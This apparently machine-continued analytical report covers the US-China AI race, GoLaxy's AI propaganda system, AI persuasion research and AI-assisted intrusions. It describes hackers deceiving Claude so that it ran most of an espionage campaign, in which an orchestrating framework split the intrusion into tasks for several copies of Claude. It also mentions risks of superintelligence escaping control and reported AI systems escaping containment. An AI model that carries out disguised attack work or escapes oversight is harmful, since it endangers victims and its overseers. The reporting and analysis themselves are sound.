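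Rendall and colleagues first argue that there is little public evidence that China is racing to AGI. They add that many of the people who say it is racing benefit from the claim, because fear of China helps companies resist regulation and win contracts. They cite a passage in which Mark Zuckerberg was still asking, in August 2026, for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". There is a precedent from the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

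However, a claim can be true even if the people making it stand to gain from it. Some companies also benefit from the opposite claim. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips to China, which is easier if Washington believes there is no race. The stronger part of the argument is the warning that talk of a race could cause one, because this could happen whether or not the people talking about it are sincere.

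### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what would follow if the people who want a race were right that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. They don't claim that either is true.

The case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It also requires superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is not at that rival's mercy. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise, China's leaders would have no reason to race.

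Now suppose that both assumptions hold and the United States starts a project. China's leaders would conclude that an American success would end their ability to deter an attack. They would have a strong reason to stop the project while they still could, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

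- China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese rival to beat.
- The United States might keep the project secret. But the project would use huge amounts of electricity, chips and well-known researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win. That would mean a very close race, in which the United States had no lead to spend on safety.

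Better security wouldn't solve the problem. Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the research, but preventing the theft would make an attack more attractive to China.

If the United States gets through this stage, it will have a system that can overpower the armed forces of a great power, including its own if the system escapes control. Escape is also more likely if the system's advantage is as decisive as assumed, because a sudden jump in capability leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Competition adds pressure to move staff and computing power away from safety.

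Even a system that obeyed its owners would be dangerous, because the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over China. That would make a coup much easier, so a project meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism could end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint. They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first:

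| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the paper's own table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. That would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the surrounding text.)

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even when the other holds back. In a trust dilemma, neither side has reason to race if it is confident the other will hold back, so the problem is creating that confidence. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that China will too. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If holding back alone scores −50 rather than 0, because it means living at a rival's mercy, the United States would have to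 be about 86% confident of China's restraint.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on risk estimates. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. A government that cared only about its own survival would then build it, despite the danger to everyone. They respond that once the risks of war and domestic tyranny are also counted, both sides would prefer that nobody build it. That is plausible, but it leaves open what a government should do when it distrusts its rival.

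### Replies to the trap

Two replies come from a 2025 collection by RAND, an American defence research organisation. In one, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks a nuclear power could counter a disarming attack with measures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, superintelligence isn't decisive, and neither side has much reason to race for it or to bomb the other's data centres. His argument avoids the trap by rejecting the main reason for racing, so it supports Ding more than Aschenbrenner. Even if he is right, leaders who wrongly feared a disarming attack could still act rashly in a crisis.

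Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in *Racing Toward Clarity* that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Governments are most likely to miscalculate when they don't know what a technology can do, and slow development prolongs that uncertainty. This is a good reply to the assumption that slower is always safer. But greater certainty helps only if neither side turns out to have gained very much. If it became clear that one side was about to win, the other would have its strongest reason yet to attack.

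The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a country can want a lead without believing that the lead would be decisive. The USCC claims only that leadership in key technologies will tip the balance of power, and Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological advantage is different from the race they criticise. So their argument succeeds against Aschenbrenner, but not against an official who wants better AI for ordinary military and economic reasons. But such an official has a much weaker case for a crash programme, because a moderate advantage doesn't justify a serious risk of war or loss of control.

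*The Manhattan Trap* is least convincing when it claims that governments could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. With general-purpose models, inspectors would have to judge what a large commercial training run was for. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, at which point counting chips wouldn't work either. They see more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if governments can't agree on limits.

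### Is China racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its main objective, and the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September he said the eventual aim was superintelligence. American executives talk in the same way, partly to attract investors and staff, and such statements don't prove that either country has a government programme to build AGI. Publishing the weights of strong models, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, also fits badly with a national plan to win by being first, because it gives the US the results too.

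China's state spending suggests that its main goal is self-reliance. The USCC cites an estimate that the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, before it set up a further fund of $47.5 billion. But most of the 26 chip factories that one research group expected China to open between 2022 and 2026 were for older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances. China officially aimed to raise national computing power by about 50% between 2023 and 2025. Leaders who expected AGI to decide the century's balance of power would probably have aimed higher. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. That order makes sense as support for Chinese chipmakers but would be strange during an all-out race. These figures are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and priorities may have changed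 since.

Leaders' speeches are more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In April 2025 Xi told the same body that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, and called for self-reliance in chips and basic software. These priorities fit AI Plus better than a race to superintelligence. However, a government that had secretly decided to race would also have reason to talk about applications in public.

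A hidden Chinese AGI programme is the hardest possibility to assess. China has run a secret national weapons project before, Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964. Estimates of smuggled chips are also uncertain enough to allow for a hidden programme. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 16 data centres the size of Horinger. But a programme on that scale would also need electricity, buildings and many of the country's best researchers, and it would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

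A secret Chinese project larger than the known companies is unlikely. It is much more plausible that the government would take over DeepSeek or Alibaba's laboratory once AGI looked close, and there might be no evidence of this today because nobody has made the decision yet. The public evidence does not support Helberg's claim. It shows companies that are trying to build AGI and a government that wants strong AI, self-reliance and widespread use. Kuiken is right that this could change quickly.

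### The security dilemma

Whether it changes may depend partly on what the United States does. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to make itself safer, and a rival that can't be sure of its intentions sees a threat and responds in kind. The first state then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted more than security. The problem is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike, as they do with AI, because outsiders can't tell what a data centre is being used for.

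The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 to protect its own security. The USCC finds that the controls spurred China's chip industry to develop faster and led to significant extra spending. It also attributes part of Beijing's push for technology to a wish to escape foreign "chokepoints" in a world that Chinese leaders see as increasingly hostile. Yet the commission treats the resulting Chinese investment as a reason for the United States to do more.

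The dilemma explains only part of this. China's big semiconductor investments began around 2014 and its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan dates from 2015, years before the controls. If Beijing wants technological leadership regardless of what Washington does, American restraint wouldn't satisfy it and might help it catch up. If it is acting mainly out of fear, an American AGI project would give it a new reason to race. The evidence suggests it has both motives, so reassurance is worth trying but risky to rely on.

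An AGI project would be especially hard to present as defensive, because its supporters have been open about what they want from it. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope that AI superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese officials could find that alarming even if they don't believe in superintelligence. If an official Chinese commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, as the USCC did, the USCC would surely have cited it as proof that China was racing.

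## The GoLaxy documents and AI-written propaganda

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shape opinion in another population. Outsiders normally learn of one when a social media company removes the fake accounts, and they can see what was posted but not how the operation was planned. In 2025, documents leaked from the Beijing company GoLaxy showed researchers the company's plans for such operations, or at least its sales pitch for them.

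GoLaxy is a spin-off from the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and has nearly 1,000 employees. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent a link to the 399 pages of GoLaxy documents to Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, in April 2025. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, and the two published their findings that August. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source appears to be an employee angry about wages and working conditions. Vanderbilt has since put the documents online.

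### The system GoLaxy describes

The main product in the documents is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The fullest public account of it comes from Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that analysed the leak in March 2026. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* summarises that analysis. The system works roughly as follows:

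1. GoLaxy collects posts and user data from Chinese and Western platforms. The documents mention 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and only 10,000 from Facebook.
2. Software profiles the people behind the posts by political stance and influence. One plan for Taiwan sorts people named in at least 50,000 news articles into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective", with at least 1,000 key people in each group.
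3. Staff build personas, which are fake people with a consistent background and way of speaking. The target in one project is at least 100 of them, able to converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English.
4. AI tools draft messages for a particular audience and rewrite each draft in several styles, so that many accounts can make the same point in different words.
5. Operators use a central dashboard to publish, comment and repost through hundreds of accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. GoLaxy keeps watching the debate and replies to opposing arguments, which it advertises as "rapid counterattacks".

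Russia's 2016 operation needed dozens or hundreds of people to write posts by hand, sometimes in poor English. AI can do most of that writing. It helps much less with keeping the accounts from being detected, because platforms look for groups of accounts that share a device or an internet address or post at odd hours. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, GoLaxy therefore gives each persona its own device, a stable address and a fixed time zone. The cost of this setup rises with every new persona, however good the language model is, and GoLaxy itself calls creating convincing accounts a bottleneck.

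### Hong Kong, Taiwan and American politicians

GoLaxy claims that when Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and just over 100 opinion leaders. It then pushed messages that played down opposition to the law. During China's Covid lockdowns, it also used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for Beijing's pandemic policies, but public opposition eventually forced the government to drop them.

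The Taiwan material is more detailed. GoLaxy's database has 170 profiles of politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. It also records each political party's attitude to China. Before the January 2024 presidential election, GoLaxy tracked 634,448 pieces of online content in a single week and recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The New York Times couldn't tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had generated and posted any such messages automatically.

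News reports disagree about what the documents contain on Americans. The New York Times reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and says that every member named is a Republican. The Online Citizen describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Since 117 appears in both accounts, somebody probably misread the Chinese, although a list of the whole Congress would include Democrats. GoLaxy also claims to follow more than 2,000 American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers. Former American officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. These lists are weak evidence of a planned campaign, because embassies and lobbyists routinely keep files on foreign politicians.

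### What the documents prove

GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work on Hong Kong or elections, and was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no ties to any government body. The last claim is hard to believe, because its own website named the Academy as its founder and a state-controlled supercomputer company is an investor. The documents list a Chinese military unit for psychological operations against Taiwan among its clients, and former officials said that American spy agencies had confirmed its work for China's security services. When the newspaper asked for comment, GoLaxy began deleting references to its government work.

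The documents are therefore probably genuine, but they are a sales pitch and can still contain exaggerations. In a New York Times essay, Goldstein and Benson called AI propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping" how states can manipulate opinion. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) says more cautiously that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In the same announcement, Benson argues that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit propaganda, but GoLaxy's own complaints about making accounts and finding money contradict him.

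The dates are another reason for doubt. Most pages have no date, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and capable Chinese models followed during 2023. The Hong Kong work of 2020 must therefore have used older software to sort people and posts, and humans must have done most of the writing. Goldstein told Thomson, a reporter for The Register, that some of the documents refer to DeepSeek, so the later material does involve modern language models. GoLaxy probably had an established monitoring business and was adding AI-written propaganda to it when the leak occurred.

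There is little evidence of GoLaxy's operations beyond the documents themselves. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of them because the company's engineers followed or befriended them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. When Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab looked again during Taiwan's local elections of November 2026, they found AI-made personas that posted about food and celebrities for months before turning to politics, but did not establish that anyone was tailoring messages to individuals as GoLaxy had proposed, according to Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections*.

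### A market for influence

GoLaxy is one of many companies selling this kind of service. Ohlberg traces the market to the Communist Party's fear of public anger at home. A 2016 directive required every level of government to respond quickly to online criticism, so police stations, courts, hospitals and universities began buying software to detect it. Many suppliers also sell tools for managing paid or volunteer commenters. Some now offer the same services on Western platforms, partly because the Chinese diaspora uses those platforms. Even officials in small cities with few foreign contacts want to control fake accounts abroad.

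OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described ChatGPT users who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. A contractor like that can satisfy its clients by counting accounts and posts, even if no American changes their mind, which explains some operations that would otherwise seem pointless. OpenAI has a commercial interest in linking criticism of data centres to Beijing, though it acknowledges that the public concern is real and that the campaign got almost no attention.

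American chip controls are unlikely to stop these companies. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked files from Geedge, another Academy spin-off, which makes internet censorship equipment. Geedge's researchers were short of advanced chips in 2024 and turned partly to older methods, but they wanted to analyse intercepted data about very large numbers of people. Writing short comments takes far less computing power, and small open-weight models can already do it.

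### Can AI change people's minds?

The best evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Leading AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation.

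| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

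AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart, which suggests that telling the truth gives persuaders little advantage.

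These results don't fit GoLaxy's design very well. A fake shoe repairer who answers a comment with 300 well-informed words in under a second will look like a machine. If the operator shortens and delays the replies to look human, most of AI's advantage over skilled people disappears. But being as persuasive as elite debaters would be a large improvement for an operation that now relies on bored contractors writing in a foreign language.

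GoLaxy's other selling point is tailoring messages to individuals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of about 77,000 British participants, found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts helped much more. A propagandist could therefore write messages without most of GoLaxy's profiles, although the profiles would still help in choosing whom to approach or harass.

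Most propaganda is something people read, without any conversation. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and colleagues tested this form in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), using articles from real foreign campaigns and imitations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read the AI versions.

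### How many people the Chinese networks reach

Most of the Chinese campaigns that companies exposed in 2025 and 2026 reached very few people. Graphika, an American firm that tracks online networks, found 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that used AI to translate and summarise Chinese state news while hiding where it came from. The accounts attracted no organic following, according to China Digital Times' *AI Assists Chinese External Propaganda* (2025). Meta reported in early 2025 that it had removed 157 Facebook accounts from a Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan before they could build a real audience. OpenAI put the two campaigns it exposed in June 2026 in the lowest of six categories on a scale of how far an operation spreads.

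Google removed more than 7,700 YouTube channels and other accounts linked to China in the second quarter of 2025. That number measures effort, since operators who expect to lose accounts make more of them. Spamouflage, a Chinese network that analysts have followed since 2019, was posing as American voters again before the 2026 midterm elections. Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) quoted Darren Linvill, who studies the network at Clemson University, as seeing "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". China's embassy said that the country had never interfered in American elections and never would, according to América TeVé's *Graphika halla cuentas de Spamouflage ligadas a China*.

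Taiwan in 2026 is the important exception. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab found 243 accounts, probably run from China, many of them posing as locksmiths, shoe repairers and stallholders. In October, 143 of them each posted a different AI-written text about the Taipei mayoral debate within seven minutes. Meta removed that batch, but the other 100 accounts drew more than 25.2 million views. Doublethink Lab had never seen numbers like that from an operation on any other platform. It linked the accounts to China using clues such as simplified Chinese characters and profile locations outside Taiwan. Beijing had already called Taiwanese claims of election meddling "fabricated".

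Doublethink Lab isn't neutral. One of its founders, who left the group in 2023, ran for mayor of Taipei for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), the accounts' main target. The group also gets US government money. But Meta removed both sets of accounts, which gives the findings some independent support.

The DPP doubled its local leadership posts from 5 to 10 in that election, while the opposition Kuomintang, which Beijing prefers, won 11. This result makes it unlikely that the fake accounts had a large effect, but it doesn't prove that they failed, because the DPP might have done better without them.

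Platforms can measure reach much better when they cooperate with researchers. Stanford University (2026) describes a study with Meta of deceptive networks in 2020. At least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active adult users there, saw the networks' posts. This shows that fake accounts can reach a large audience, but we can infer little about China from the figure because two-thirds of the networks were out to make money and the networks operated from six continents.

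### From the experiment to the field

The persuasion experiments used paid participants who had agreed to talk, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through Threads may give a post two seconds, and can easily ignore a stranger who wants a long political discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves argue that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

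The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. So a propagandist would have to reach voters shortly before an election or keep talking to them for months. Voters also hear from the other side, which can use AI too.

The records of failed operations are biased. OpenAI can observe only people who use its models, and many Chinese operators run open-weight models on their own machines. Investigators also catch careless networks more easily than careful ones, so a very successful covert operation might be missing from the record. Still, an operation that changed millions of votes would need a lot of visible activity, and researchers searched hard for such activity in Taiwan.

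Persuasion may also be the wrong test for some operations. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents that involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. CNN's *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes how operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States. They also planned a fake obituary for another dissident, and rumours of that person's death appeared online in 2023. An operation like this can succeed by silencing one person, even if nobody else sees its posts. Linvill likewise judges Spamouflage better at suppressing information than at persuading Americans.

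The same official asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the official returned weeks later with prompts suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. A company's safeguards do little to stop an operator who can switch to an open-weight model or write the plan without AI.

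### American influence operations and the offices that closed

The United States has run similar operations against China. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorised a covert CIA campaign in 2019 to turn Chinese opinion against the government. According to former officials, a small team used false identities on Chinese social media and passed damaging stories about Xi's government to foreign news outlets. Reuters couldn't establish whether this had any effect.

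Three months later, Reuters revealed that the American military had used fake accounts, including at least 300 on X, to disparage Chinese Covid vaccines in the Philippines, beginning in 2020. In Muslim countries, the campaign claimed that the vaccines contained pork. A senior defence official acknowledged the programme, which ended in 2021. The campaign is at least as disturbing as anything in the GoLaxy documents, because people who believed its messages could have died from refusing a vaccine.

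American operations have also struggled to find an audience. In *Unheard Voice* (2022), Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined a pro-Western network that criticised Russia, China and Iran. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the American military. The network's average tweet received about half a like, and only 19% of its accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Operators' poor understanding of foreigners therefore can't fully explain China's weak results.

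The American military wants AI for this work too. The Intercept reported in 2024 that US special forces were looking for technology to create convincing fake people online. In 2025 it reported on another special forces document, which sought AI that would monitor online debate, reply to posts and suppress opposing arguments, a description close to GoPro. Both documents list what the military wanted, and they are no better evidence of a working system than GoLaxy's brochures. AI-run accounts are already active in American domestic politics, though. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 of them arguing about federal elections on X, and Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 promoting messages in line with the second Trump administration.

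The Trump administration ended much of the US government's public tracking of foreign propaganda when it dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that had warned the public about it. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) explains that the administration's supporters accused such offices of censoring Americans by asking platforms to remove posts about the 2020 election and Covid vaccines. Spy agencies still collect information on foreign campaigns, and the State Department gave Doublethink Lab $75,000 in July 2026 to counter Chinese operations in Taiwan's elections.

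Even before the closures, intelligence officials never assessed whether foreign campaigns had changed anyone's mind, because that would have meant searching through Americans' posts. So the closures have mainly deprived the public of early warnings. Most of those now come from companies and universities, which choose what to look for and what to publish. Nearly all the public evidence on both countries comes from their reports, leaks and American journalism. Nobody in China could safely publish an equivalent investigation, so Chinese operations in Chinese and on Chinese platforms are probably underreported.

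### Political slant in the models

A government can also influence opinion without fake accounts, through what chatbots tell their users. The American plan called for a study of Communist Party messages in Chinese models, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, published one in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in this result because its government wants other countries to buy American AI, but academic work points the same way. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from both countries. The most restrictive Chinese models refused about a third, while the American ones refused very few.

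American models have a political slant of a different kind. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as leaning left. There is no sign that Washington ordered this slant, and the Trump administration objects to it. The Chinese state requires companies to control political content, so when a Chinese model leaves out an answer, the omission may be deliberate.

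Chatbot conversations resemble the experiments in which AI was persuasive much more closely than fake accounts' posts do. Users start the conversation, expect long answers full of facts and know they are talking to a machine. In one study of Taiwanese voters, about 28% of those who opposed nuclear power or were undecided supported it after chatting with DeepSeek or ChatGPT, according to World Journal's *台灣選民新趨勢 滑Threads+問AI*. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have changed their answer anyway, or how long the change lasted. But if Chinese open-weight models keep spreading abroad, their answers about Taiwan or Xinjiang could eventually reach more willing listeners than GoLaxy's personas do. Developers who build on those models can retrain them to remove the censorship, though many will have no commercial reason to.

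## The Claude Code espionage campaign and the AI-assisted intrusions that followed

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, usually to steal information and sometimes to prepare for sabotage. People who run fake accounts use AI mainly to write, but an AI agent with a command line can carry out much of an intrusion itself. The first large case to become public was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

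### How the campaign worked

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the activity in mid-September 2025. The hackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

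Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* puts the number at up to four and adds that, according to the company, the US government was not successfully breached.

The hackers had built a framework, a program that divided each intrusion into tasks for several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Claude then did most of the work, and people made the main decisions:

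| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Getting in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to use them (1–4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
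| Moving through the network | Collected credentials, such as passwords, and worked out what each one opened | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the results by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take out (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't say whether it counted hours, commands or decisions, which could give quite different shares. In the two timed examples, people spent only about 3 to 5% of the total time. The estimate covers only tactical work, so it leaves out building the framework and deciding whom to spy on, both of which took human skill. AI clearly did most of the labour, but Anthropic's description of the attack as "largely executed without human intervention"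 is generous, since people approved the attacks and the thefts.

### Mistakes, a correction and missing evidence

Claude made many mistakes. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It acknowledges it can see only how people use Claude, so it may have missed anything the hackers did with other models. The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote little malware of their own.

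The first accounts exaggerated the attack's speed. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reported thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this within days, and its report now describes thousands of requests at the peak, with several operations per second. At three per second, 5,000 requests would take nearly half an hour.

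Claude chose each step based on the results of the last one, which is better evidence that it was working autonomously than the request rate, which Anthropic treats as proof. The rate rules out a person typing each command, but ordinary scanning software is much faster and involves no AI.

Security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. When a security company exposes an intrusion, it normally publishes technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their systems for them. Anthropic's report contains none. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the company's transparency but asked how it discovered the attack, how it identified the group as Chinese-backed and which organisations the group targeted, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's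 AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. It had good reason to keep the victims' names private, but that doesn't explain why it didn't publish the attackers' internet addresses. Publishing them might not have helped other defenders much, though, because hackers who use common tools leave much the same traces as many others.

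The report could both hurt and help Anthropic commercially. Spies' use of Claude is embarrassing for the company, but the report also shows how capable Claude is and recommends AI for cyber defence. Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the campaign, because the governments and companies it says it notified could have contradicted it. How autonomously Claude acted is less certain, because Anthropic holds the logs.

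### Why attribution is hard to check

Attribution means judging who is behind an intrusion and how confident one can be in that judgement. Investigators first have to show that a set of accounts and servers belongs to one group. They then have to connect the group to a country, which is harder because hackers rent servers all over the world. Connecting it to a government is harder still, because a hacker in China may be an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a criminal who sells stolen data to whoever will pay.

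Anthropic claimed "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind GTG-1002. Mint reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on the hackers' digital infrastructure and "other clues". Fox Business noted that no independent agency had confirmed the conclusion, and Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called it "unfounded speculation".

Anthropic's conclusion is plausible because the targets fit a spy agency better than a criminal gang. The company may also have had better evidence than most investigators get, since it can read the instructions that hackers give its model and may have their registration and payment details. But outsiders can't see this evidence, and "high confidence" is too vague to test against a record of past attributions. If the company were wrong, the public would probably never find out.

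### From Claude to DeepSeek

Closing the accounts stopped one group from using one company's model. In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, reported that hackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek against governments and banks. Hunt.io has documented two China-linked campaigns that used AI agents, according to the security vendor Security Arsenal. In one, Chinese-speaking operators targeted the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and Indonesia's foreign ministry.

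Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an autonomous AI attack on 13 August 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Security Arsenal describes eight agents working together while people set the tasks and supervised. Tenable groups the case with six other incidents, some of which involved AI systems that escaped their developers' containment. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make the attacks sound alarming.

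In August 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a failed operation by a Chinese hacker who used the alias "knaithe". Unit 42 doesn't claim that this person worked for the state. The hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent called Hermes, which mainly used DeepSeek as its model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers*.

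In one session the agent found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw. It judged that one of them might be vulnerable, attacked it and failed. It then chose another program, which ran on more than 647,000 servers visible online, and narrowed down the candidates within minutes. Unit 42 estimates that this would have taken a person hundreds of hours. None of the agent's attacks succeeded, but the hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded against three.

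All three successes came from a single flaw in one company's equipment, and the agent was working on other products, so this doesn't prove that people are better hackers than DeepSeek. But the setup never broke into anything, which makes it hard to accept Unit 42's description of it as "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Unit 42 discovered the operation only because the agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's files to the internet.

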